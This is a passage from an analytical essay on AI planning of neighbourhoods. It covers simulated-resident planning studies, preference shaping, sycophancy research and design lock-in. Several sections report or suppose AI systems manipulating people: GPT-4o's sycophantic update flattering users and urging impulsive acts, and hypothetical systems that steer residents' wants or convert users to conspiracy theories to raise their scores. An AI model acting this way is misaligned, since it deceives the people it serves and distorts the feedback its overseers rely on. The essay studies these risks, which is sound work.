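AI systems were drawing up neighbourhood plans before most of these studies of twins appeared. *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that treated a neighbourhood as a network of plots, roads and junctions, and placed schools, hospitals, shops, offices and parks one at a time. The researchers scored each completed plan, and the program gradually learned which choices raised the score, a method called reinforcement learning. After about two days of training and more than a million trial plans, it could lay out a new neighbourhood in under a second.

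Zheng and colleagues chose the scores. Service was the share of five basic needs, such as education and shopping, that residents could meet within 500 metres of home. Ecology was the share of the area that parks and green space served. For plans that included roads, they also scored how dense and well connected the roads were. On two real neighbourhoods in Beijing, where existing roads and housing stayed in place, the program scored higher than all eight professional planners who did the same task. In one neighbourhood, it beat the best planner by 13.6 percent on service and 15.4 percent on ecology.

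This is a fair comparison of how well people and a program can maximise two numbers, but those numbers may not measure how good a neighbourhood is. The researchers also produced two contrasting plans for the same place by changing the weight on service and the number of facilities or parks required. One plan scored 0.71 on service and 0.60 on ecology, and the other scored 0.43 and 0.89. The program could not tell which plan residents would prefer, because the researchers had made that choice when they set the requirements.

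Zheng and colleagues also asked 100 trained designers to choose between pairs of plans without knowing which came from the program. The designers had no clear preference in most pairs, though they clearly preferred the program's plan in a few. They did not live in either neighbourhood. The researchers acknowledge that a real plan would also have to deal with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification, in which richer newcomers push up rents. They describe the program as an assistant to human planners.

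Later systems try to include residents by simulating them. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), one language model plays the planner and others play residents, who list the facilities they need most and comment on a draft. *LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024; latest version 2026) has simulated residents live in the plan for a day. The researchers created 300 residents from census statistics for a district of Beijing and did the same for one in Berlin. Each resident went to work, shopped and moved around a map, and wrote comments after every trip on the places involved. Another AI model read the comments, looked at the map and changed what some plots were for. The researchers repeated this three times.

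In Beijing, for example, simulated workers described an industrial strip as useful but far from shade, seating and everyday shops. The AI planner turned three plots there into a park, a recreation area and offices. These changes seem sensible, and the real workers might agree with them, but the simulated workers' comments came from a public map and from what a language model had learned about industrial areas in general. Someone would have to visit the strip to find out, for instance, whether people already ate lunch under trees behind a warehouse.

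The researchers again chose the scores. They averaged access to services, access to parks and the share of residents' stated needs that could be met within 500 metres. In Beijing this average rose from 0.40 to 0.76. A large rise is unsurprising, because the planner could check the average after each change and undo any change that lowered it. The simulated residents' satisfaction, which an AI model rated from 1 to 5, rose only from 2.57 to 2.69. In Berlin satisfaction rose more, from 2.57 to 3.12. Ni and colleagues simulated each plan only once because of the cost, so the small rise in Beijing may be chance.

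Even the comments were not fully independent of the scores. The instructions to the simulated residents suggested that a service more than about 500 metres away could count as a burden, and the score used the same distance. A plan that brought services within 500 metres would therefore tend to receive better comments and a higher score, whether or not real people in Beijing or Berlin mind a longer walk.

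Three researchers from the project checked the satisfaction ratings for 50 of the simulated residents and agreed with the AI model 86 percent of the time. They were judging whether the ratings fitted the simulated days, so their agreement doesn't show that the days resembled anyone's life. Ni and colleagues say real use would require public debate and checks by the communities affected. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024), which describes a similar system, likewise says the aim is not to replace real residents. *Intelli-Planner* (2026), which plans areas in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, weights its measures equally, and that is also a choice about what matters.

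All these experiments were run on computers, and nobody has lived in the resulting neighbourhoods. The experiments show that AI can search possible layouts much faster than people can and revise a layout in response to comments, but they hardly test whether it has learned how a place works. A simulated resident could complain that the street market was too small without any information about the baker's yard.

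### Central control among AI systems

Hayek argued that scattered knowledge makes central planning worse than a market. Two experiments in 2026 tested related claims without involving residents and got opposite results.

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes the writer Rohit Krishnan's test of how best to organise several AI models, using 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In one arrangement, a strong model acted as a central hub. It split each task among three other models, then criticised and revised their results. In a market arrangement, three models bid for each task, and a judge's assessment of the winner's answer affected that model's reputation in later rounds. A strong model also did every task alone.

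| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Central hub | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The hub cost four times as much as the market and did worse. But a single model did as well as the market for only slightly more money, so the result does not show that dispersed decisions are better in general. It may only show that dividing a task and recombining the parts is hard. The market did best on reasoning, partly because it could try another model when an answer failed, and it alone found the right answer to one probability problem. The single model did best on coding, where it helps to keep the whole design in mind.

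Krishnan admits that the sample is small. The tasks were also very different from town planning. The models shared a goal, a judge could mark their answers, and a bad answer harmed no one. Retrying a probability problem is also much easier than rebuilding a market hall. In Hayek's account, markets work because people know different things about their own circumstances, whereas these models' assessments of even their own abilities were poor.

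*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. Polycentric planning means planning by several partly independent centres, but the simulation had only one planner. The paper scores each system by adding up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner had the lowest loss in all 15 main simulated economies. In the ten used for development, its average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market.

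Fernández Salguero warns that the simulation's rules favoured the planner. The simulation scattered 140 firms among the industries. In one typical case, this left 40.7 percent of industries without any firms, and no firm could move into them. In a real town, someone would probably notice the lack of a bakery and open one. The planner had a table of what each industry needed from the others, but the firms did not use it. The simulation also counted the planner's violations of people's rights as zero, whatever the planner did.

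In the simulation, the planner received estimates of demand that were wrong by only about 3 percent on average, so it started with much of the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise assume that knowledge can move to the centre and ask what would follow. Neither shows whether a town's AI system would obtain that knowledge.

### Answers that people have reasons to distort

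The people who answered Park and colleagues' survey gained nothing by exaggerating, but residents may gain a good deal if their answers decide where the bus stops. Fernández Salguero tests this problem in a simulation where each of 1,500 participants reports a need and receives a share equal to that report divided by the average report. An auditor roughly estimates each participant's true need, and participants lose something if their report differs from the estimate. Exaggerating by 15 to 140 percent left them worse off on average.

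But in this test everyone exaggerated at once. The average share was then the same as if everyone had told the truth, so exaggeration could bring penalties but no average gain. The test doesn't show what happens when one household lies and the others are honest. If a household with average needs exaggerated by 20 percent, and the auditor's estimate was exact, it would come out about 18 percent ahead under the paper's formula, because the heavier penalty applies only above 24 percent. A town could set the limit lower, but it would then punish more honest households whose needs the auditor had misjudged.

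A system could watch what residents do and rely less on what they say. Watching would have helped to predict how people played the games in Park and colleagues' study, which interviews could not do. But residents can also act in misleading ways, for example by riding a bus they do not need because they know the town closes empty routes. Watching also misses demand for services the town does not offer, such as an evening clinic.

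### Wants that come only with experience

The women who entered the Ahmedabad housing lottery in 1987 all wanted a house, yet most of the winners never moved in or later left. Digital twins that perfectly predicted the women's answers would have led a planner to make the same mistake. To advise the women well, the planner had to foresee how isolated they would feel if they moved.

A person's answers two weeks later are therefore a poor measure of a planner's success, though they are useful for judging twins. Jia and colleagues' test on later survey answers comes closer, but their participants had not moved into a newly designed neighbourhood in the meantime. Anthropic has said it will follow a small group of users to see whether Claude improves their lives over time. A study like that could compare what people first asked for with what they later found worthwhile.

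*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that AI cannot, even in principle, close this gap, because a large model summarises patterns from past markets but can't supply the forward-looking knowledge that people discover when they try something new. Its data cover 127 AI companies and what predicts their survival, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can forecast how a family will feel about a new home.

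The argument is also too strong, because other people have often already been through something similar to what is new for a resident. Other families had moved to the edge of other cities before 1987. A system that had studied them could have warned the Ahmedabad women that people in their position often became isolated, even if every woman expected to be fine. The system would need records of how earlier movers fared, which many governments never collected. This approach would work less well for a design with few precedents, such as Brasília.

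Residents' feelings can also change more than once. In Addis Ababa, the lottery winners' early isolation mostly faded. An AI system might correctly forecast both the loneliness and the recovery, but a family would still have to decide whether several lonely years were worth it. Later approval would not always show that the plan was good, since people can get used to a bad arrangement, and a system may change the preferences it is trying to satisfy.

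### A trial in real neighbourhoods

A city could learn much more by testing AI plans on services that people actually use. Suppose it has 40 similar neighbourhoods and enough money to make one change in each, such as longer clinic hours, a new bus route or a rebuilt square. A lottery would assign ten neighbourhoods to each of these methods:

- City planners decide as they normally would.
- An AI system decides from existing records.
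- An AI system decides after interviewing residents, with human interviewers for those who prefer them.
- Residents decide at public meetings, with paid experts to advise them but no AI.

An elected council would be able to veto any plan. Residents of all 40 neighbourhoods would help choose the main measures of success before anyone drew up a plan. Otherwise the researchers' score could determine the winner, as it did in the layout experiments.

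Before each change, the AI system, the planners and several long-standing residents would write separate predictions of how particular households would answer a survey, how often those households would use the new service, what would go wrong and whether people would want to keep the change three years later. The researchers would compare these with simple guesses, such as everyone behaving as they had the year before. An organisation with no interest in selling AI would then follow the same households, including any that moved away.

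The trial could also measure how much residents exaggerate their needs. In the neighbourhoods with AI interviews, half of the households would give answers that affected the plan. The interviewer would tell the rest, truthfully, that their answers were only for research. If households whose answers counted claimed to need the bus much more than the others did, but then rode it no more often, the city would know roughly how much to distrust such claims.

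With ten neighbourhoods for each method, the researchers could detect only large differences, so other cities would need to repeat the trial. The predictions could still help to decide between the two positions that blame planners' ignorance. If an AI system predicted survey answers well but kept missing practical problems that the long-standing residents had foreseen, that would support the view that much local knowledge is never recorded. If the system foresaw those problems after interviewing people, and its plans were still popular three years later, it would be much harder to argue that AI must repeat the old planners' mistakes.

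## Whether feedback and personalization correct a design or reshape residents

An AI system that knew exactly what residents wanted could still use that knowledge badly. People who expect AI to avoid the old planners' mistakes also count on it to keep revising a design and to tailor it to each person. Both require the system to rely on residents' reactions, and it can get better reactions either by improving the town or by changing what residents expect of the town.

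### When revision works

Repeated revision works best when mistakes show up soon. It also requires a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer is meant to improve, that stays accurate after the system starts optimizing for it. The people who report on the results must be independent of the system, so that it does not set their standards or discourage them from complaining.

A bus timetable comes close to meeting all three conditions. If the 7.40 leaves before the hospital's night shift ends, nurses miss it the same morning. The number of people left at the stop is a fair measure of whether the bus serves them, and the bus company cannot change the nurses' minds about when their shift ends. Even so, the timetable meets the conditions less well over time. After ten years, the people who found the buses useless will have bought cars or moved away, and most of the remaining passengers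 will be people the timetable suits.

A way of raising children meets the conditions much less well, partly because its results take decades to appear. If a town's AI system instead revised lessons each term to improve test scores, the scores could rise simply because the lessons covered only what was on the test. The children, once grown, would also judge their upbringing partly by standards it had given them.

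### Changing what people want

Suppose the residents of a new district want 8 units of shared space, such as courtyards and workshops, and have 3. If we measure dissatisfaction by the shortfall, it is 5. Building a unit costs 2, and persuading residents to want one unit less costs 1. A system with instructions to remove dissatisfaction as cheaply as possible would choose persuasion:

| | Units residents want | Units they have | Dissatisfaction | Cost |
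|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 3 | 5 | – |
| After building | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| After persuasion | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Preference shaping means making a design score better by changing what people want from it. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a system that tries thousands of messages and keeps the ones that lead to fewer complaints might settle on stories about noisy courtyards, which put residents off wanting courtyards.

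It would also be hard to notice if the system partly corrected the design and partly reshaped residents. Suppose residents want five courtyards, which cost 2 each to build. If talking residents out of the first two would cost 1 each, and out of the rest 3 each, the cheapest plan is to talk them out of two and build three, for a total of 8. A council that saw three new courtyards and no complaints would probably be too pleased to look for signs that residents had been persuaded to want less.

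Changing people's minds is often reasonable. Residents who learn that five more courtyards would take the land set aside for a clinic may decide that three are enough. The system in the example goes wrong by picking messages for their effect on its score, whether or not they are true. The council could prevent this by fixing the target at 8, since changing residents' minds would then no longer raise the score. But residents who had changed their minds because of the clinic would get five courtyards they no longer wanted.

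### Whose wants should count

The general form of this problem is the subject of Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train AI systems to maximise a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and they treat a person's preferences as one fixed function of this kind. Carroll and colleagues instead let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's own actions can change. If θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, θ₁ the next one and so on, a system that tries to please the person at every step maximises the sum

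R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

where each term is the score that the person, as they are at that moment, gives to what the AI has just done.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so he scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer and he scores each later one at 100. Three showings add up to 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will always convert him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could describe influence that most people would welcome, such as piano lessons that Bob hates at first but that lead him to love playing. We can't tell from the scores alone which kind of influence is legitimate.

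They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find that each either rewards bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. Six of them show the range:

| What the system tries to satisfy | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| People's wants at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Their wants at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
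| Their wants at the start | It holds people to views they have outgrown |
| The wants they would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| One set of wants chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wants they might come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Defenders of AI design often reply that a system should defer to considered preferences, meaning what people would want after careful, well-informed thought. This is better than obeying every passing wish, but someone still has to decide whose careful thought counts and when it is finished. People can also come to dislike the lives their considered preferences lead to. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An AI that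 served this ambition would push him into a life he came to hate.

The most cautious rule in the table accepts a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Building the courtyards passes if residents who would be happy with 3 units don't mind having 8. If building them raises everyone's rent, those residents would object, and the rule might leave the district as it is. The rule suits decisions that are easy to postpone, but planners of a new town have to choose some number of courtyards before it opens.

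### Approval as a target

Something like preference shaping can happen even if a developer only wants to know whether users are happy. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, too ready to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

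OpenAI trains its models on several signals, such as whether answers are correct and safe. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' approval and released the model.

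The episode partly supports people who trust revision, because OpenAI saw the problem over the first weekend and began restoring the old version on the Monday. But the user ratings meant to improve the model had probably helped make it worse, and early users' approval had hidden the fault. The testers who noticed something were judging the model against a written account of how it should behave. A town that relied on satisfaction scores would likewise need some people assigned to question them.

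In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent).

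The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In one typical pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and sent Claude's wording unchanged. An assistant with an excellent average record might therefore do much worse with family matters, which make up a large part of a way of life.

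Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was well below average where there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. But it was above average where someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because the person did not know the belief was false. Ratings like these can help identify mistakes that users notice, but they are much less useful for identifying mistakes that change how users see things.

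These figures are limited, partly because people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some may want to be told what to do, which is not always bad for them. The researchers saw only single conversations, not what happened afterwards, so they could seldom tell whether a risk led to harm. Newer versions of Claude have since replaced the models in the study.

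An obvious remedy is to measure long-term outcomes. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on this, and OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues show why this helps with some problems. A website optimized only for the next click will run misleading headlines, whereas one optimized for the next year will account for the loss of readers' trust. But a longer view also gives a system time to use slower kinds of influence and benefit from them, as it does with Bob.

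Long-term satisfaction can also be the wrong thing to measure. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, so she would count as a success in a satisfaction survey ten years later. It is safer to also measure outcomes that persuasion alone can't improve, such as Alice's blood pressure, or whether a resident has a neighbour who would lend her money, which researchers asked the women in Ahmedabad. These are still proxies, and they leave out much of what people care about.

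### How much flattery changes people

Tailoring answers to a person seems to make flattery worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it should not, each in the voice of an invented user. Putting a profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while long neutral texts lowered it slightly. The models may therefore be reacting partly to the presence of any personal material, not only to information about the user. OpenAI had promised more personalization as part of its response to the sycophantic update, and this could undermine the rest of that response.

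Bhattacharjee and colleagues found less support for the common belief that people teach models to flatter by preferring flattering answers. In three large collections of human judgements, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often when agreeing was right. The result depended on who was judging and how. When a user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost on a public site for comparing chatbots. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won.

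Flattery can affect how people deal with one another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their lives with an AI. Some talked to an AI that the researchers had set to take their side. On a 7-point scale, these people rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to make amends, than people who talked to a less agreeable AI. They also rated the AI's answers more highly and trusted it more. The experiment compares two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether either was better or worse than talking to nobody.

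Longer use has smaller effects, but they are relevant to a town. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that divided 1,364 Americans among a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and none at all. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterwards, users of the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. They had also become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. If an app had the same effect on a whole district, the app's ratings could go up while residents grew slightly less happy with their neighbours.

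*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the gloomier predictions. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. After these discussions, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to an AI. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had expected the discussions to push people further apart.

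Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the AI and allowed for its bias. On questions with a correct answer, talking to it made them more accurate. When the researchers told the AI to flatter more, this benefit to opposing sides largely disappeared, but people did not move further apart than they would have without an AI. Users also rated the extra flattery as slightly less useful. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

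These results partly conflict with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. In their final experiment, 54.6 percent of 500 people preferred the flattering AI to a neutral and a challenging one. People may like flattery only up to a point. They may also want facts when they invest and sympathy when they have quarrelled with a sister. This suggests that a town's AI adviser might help a household choose a heating plan quite well and still be a poor judge of its family disputes.

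Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more alike, though not more extreme. Becoming more alike is fine if people are all moving towards the right answer to a sum, but it is less clearly good if everyone in a town gets the same advice about how to spend a Sunday.

### Different surfaces and similar lives

Personalization could make homes and routines look varied while people live in much the same way. An assistant might give each household its own breakfast time, playlist and route to work, while all of them worked the same hours, ordered ready-made meals and left decisions about the street to the app. Conversely, two villages might use the same app and still have different rules about who owns the pasture, who looks after the old and which days are holy.

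In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that AI models tend to give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. They also gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real use and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

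Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. For example, a metaphor about a river and one about a thief are still both short English texts about time. The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

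Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found little variety in the models' metaphors for time. Among 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of answers compared time to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tested. Asking for a more original metaphor raised the measured variety, but the researchers could not show that it produced more distinct ideas.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing human comparison, using 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had also answered. Answers from different models, 23 in all, had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. The study had only about three human answers per request and tested only models that anyone can download, some of them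 very small. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that the models merely reflect how alike people are.

Differences in style can hide how similar models' answers are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and concluded that they "say similar things in different words". The models differed most in how they opened and closed an answer, whether they used headings and how rich their vocabulary was. Models released between 2024 and 2026 became more repetitive individually but less like one another on most of the measures that changed. A town whose residents used several companies' assistants might therefore get more variety than a town with a single supplier, though more in style than in substance.

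All four studies gave the models the same requests without telling them anything about a particular person. A personal assistant that knows a household well might give much more varied advice. The studies also concern writing, and nobody has measured whether people who use the same assistant come to live alike. To find out, researchers would have to track households' working hours, living arrangements, customs and shared decisions over several years, not just the variety of an app's suggestions.

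### Practices that need a group

Even truly different advice for each person could damage things people do together. Suppose a town of 100 households has a Saturday market, and the traders need at least 60 of them to come. Each household's assistant finds that home delivery would be more convenient, and the household values that convenience at 1. It also values having a market in town at 3, whether or not it goes every week.

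The first 40 households to switch each gain 1, and the market survives. When one more household switches, the traders leave and all 100 households lose 3. The 41 switches have gained those households 41 in total, but the town has lost 300. Every assistant advised its own household correctly, because a single household usually makes no difference to whether the market survives. A planner who measured each household's satisfaction with its deliveries would see nothing wrong until the traders had left.

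A local language can decline in a similar way. A tutor that chooses the most useful language for each child may recommend the national one every time, and each recommendation makes the local language less useful for the next child. Good translation could speed the decline, because grandparents and grandchildren would no longer need a common language to talk. It could also help save the language by letting people use it when they see a doctor or file a tax return. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether families still speak the language at home.

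Defenders of personalization can reply that assistants could help people act together. Each household might agree to shop at the market twice a month if 59 others do the same, and the assistants could collect the promises in an afternoon. This could rescue many markets, but the system would have to ask households about the market as well as about their own shopping. It also works less well for customs that depend on people not bargaining over them. Going to a neighbour's funeral to pay respects is slightly different from going because an assistant has arranged for others to come to one's own.

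Communities could also train their own models, as Thinking Machines recommends for organisations. A fishing village's model could learn which days the boats stay in harbour and stop booking appointments during the blessing of the fleet. The varied results from human judgements give this idea some support, because they suggest that a model's behaviour depends on whose preferences it is trained on. But they may also reflect differences in how researchers asked the questions.

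A village's own model might still be less distinctive than it seemed. Qiu and colleagues followed two models through training and found that the early stages gave each its own manner, while later stages generally brought their answers closer in overall meaning. These were developers' models, so a village might get a different result. The village would also have to decide whose habits the model learned. If the elders supplied most of the examples, the model could hold young people to customs the village would otherwise have dropped, which is also the fault of a system that serves only people's original wants.

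### How to tell learning from steering

In the courtyard example, dissatisfaction falls from 5 to 0 whether the system builds more courtyards or persuades residents to want fewer, so a satisfaction survey can't show which happened. Measuring the number of courtyards residents want separately from the number they have can show this. If the system is learning from residents, the number they have should move towards the number they first wanted, but if it is steering them, the number they want should move towards the number they already have.

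People's wants change even without AI, so the city would need a comparison. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how someone would have changed if the AI had done nothing. Nobody can observe that departure for one resident, but the city could use a lottery to leave some neighbourhoods without the system, and an organisation that doesn't sell AI could ask people in both groups the same questions each year. A difference between the groups would show that the system had changed what people wanted, though not whether the change was bad.

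A further test would vary how much the system gains from persuading residents. The city could pay most of the building costs in half of the neighbourhoods that use the system, again chosen by lottery, so that a courtyard there cost the system's budget 0.5 instead of 2. Persuasion would still cost 1, so it would no longer be the cheaper option there. Residents everywhere would pay the same rent and receive the same facts about costs. If people lost interest in courtyards mainly where courtyards were expensive for the system, it would be reasonable to suspect that the system was steering them.

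Residents without courtyards might also get used to having none. The city could check by comparing them with residents of neighbourhoods that have equally few courtyards but where the system is not allowed to send messages. If interest in courtyards fell just as far there, the messages probably did not cause the decline.

Independent reviewers could also check whether the system's messages were true and whether they included the case for the more expensive option. Some years later, an interviewer could show residents what they had first asked for and the messages they had received, then ask whether they were glad to have changed their minds. It would be a good sign if a resident said that the point about the clinic had convinced her. If she was surprised that she had ever wanted a courtyard, her response would be harder to interpret, since she might have forgotten or the system might have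 been very good at persuasion.

These tests would work best for adults and for things that a city can count. They would be much less conclusive for people whom a system had taught since childhood, because there would be no earlier record of what those people wanted. Researchers could at least compare them with people of the same age who grew up without the system, and see whether they disagreed as often with the system and with one another.

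## Whether residents can leave or undo a design

A town could run every test for steering and still approve a bad design, so its residents also need to be able to abandon it. If they can, the design is only a failed experiment, as New Harmony was. Tanzania's resettled farmers, by contrast, often had no house to go back to.

All four positions depend to some extent on whether residents can leave or undo a design. An ignorant planner does less damage if residents can return to what they had. Optimists expect an AI system to correct its mistakes, which it can do only while they are still easy to undo. An operator has more reason to treat residents well if they can leave, and Nozick's framework depends on a right to leave.

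A design is locked in once people can no longer change it at a reasonable cost. This can happen in four ways:

- Buildings and streets are expensive to move. If planners leave out roads for private cars because they expect driverless buses, residents can't easily give up the buses.
- Institutions and contracts give someone the right to keep a design going. A council that signs a 25-year contract with an operator may have to pay heavily to end it.
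- Residents lose skills and come to depend on the system. Once the last clerk who could draw up a bus timetable has retired, switching off the software means having no timetable.
- Residents' values change, so nobody wants to undo a design to which most people would once have objected.

With enough money, people can move a road or end a contract. Money is less useful for recovering a skill that nobody has anymore, and it doesn't help people who no longer want what they lost.

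### The value of being able to withdraw

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a planner who can develop a tract of land now or later. Because development is permanent and the planner will know more about its benefits later, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

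The same reasoning applies to a way of life. Suppose a design has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to a town and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10, compared with carrying on as before. If the town adopts it irrevocably, it gains on average

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Suppose the town can instead run a trial that costs 1, reveals whether the design is good and lets everyone withdraw. The town keeps a good design and drops a bad one, so the trial is worth

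0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

More generally, if V is the uncertain worth of the design and E stands for an average over the possibilities, the chance to find out before choosing is worth

E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0).

Here a town that learns the truth gets either 10 or 0, with an expected value of 6. A town that must choose without knowing adopts the design, with an expected value of 2. The trial is therefore worth running as long as the losses from running it are less than the difference of 4. This holds even if the town is not averse to risk, because the comparison uses only expected values.

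The result does depend on the trial being a good one:

| What the town does | Average worth |
|---|---|
| Adopts the design irrevocably | 2 |
| Runs a trial that reveals the truth and allows free withdrawal | 5 |
| Runs a trial that reveals the truth but allows no withdrawal | 1 |
| Runs a trial that reveals nothing | 1 |
| Runs a trial that gives the right verdict 70 percent of the time | 2 |
| Runs a trial after which withdrawal costs 7.5 | 2 |
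| Runs a trial that wins residents over even if the design is bad | 1 |

Fisher points out that waiting has value only if people learn something from it and can still act on what they learn. If either condition fails, the town has spent 1 and gained nothing by waiting.

A trial may also give the wrong result. If the result is right with probability r, and the town follows it, the trial is worth 10r − 5. When r is 70 percent, the trial is worth no more than adopting the design at once. A trial that ends too early can give the wrong result, as a three-year trial of the Addis Ababa flats would have.

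Deciding what to do is harder when a trial changes the people who judge it. Suppose residents always get used to a bad design and vote to keep it. By their original standards, the town ends up with a design worth −10 as often as it would have without a trial, and it loses 1 by holding a trial whose vote could go only one way. By their new standards, they may have gained 10. The formula doesn't determine which standards to use, and people who disagree about a designed way of life may disagree mainly about that.

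Families in a slum also lose something every year that they wait for better homes, and if this raised the cost of the trial above 4, the town should build at once. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes a similar point about climate change, where postponing action avoids spending that could not be recovered but allows irreversible warming. It also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A town might likewise learn more by asking whether residents want the design than by refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

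### Streets and plots that outlast their reasons

Boeing (2020) argues that a city's first layout of streets and plots determines its structure for centuries, and that twentieth-century planners who put driving first locked generations into depending on cars. Some old roads have certainly lasted. *Elementary processes governing the evolution of road networks* (2012) follows the roads in an area north of Milan over almost 200 years. According to Per Square Mile's *Seeing historical processes in road networks' patterns* (2012), nearly 90 percent of the area's 100 most vital routes today already existed in 1833. But many of these roads may have survived because they still connect the same towns, and so still serve their purpose.

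Georgia's land lotteries are a better test. In the first third of the nineteenth century, after the eviction of the Creeks and Cherokee, the state gave more than two-thirds of its territory to white settlers in eight lotteries. Speculators had recently bribed officials in two notorious land scandals, so the state wanted a method that was hard to corrupt. Surveyors marked out a uniform grid before each draw, with plot sizes that varied from lottery to lottery. Once the winners had their land, the grid was no longer needed to prevent fraud.

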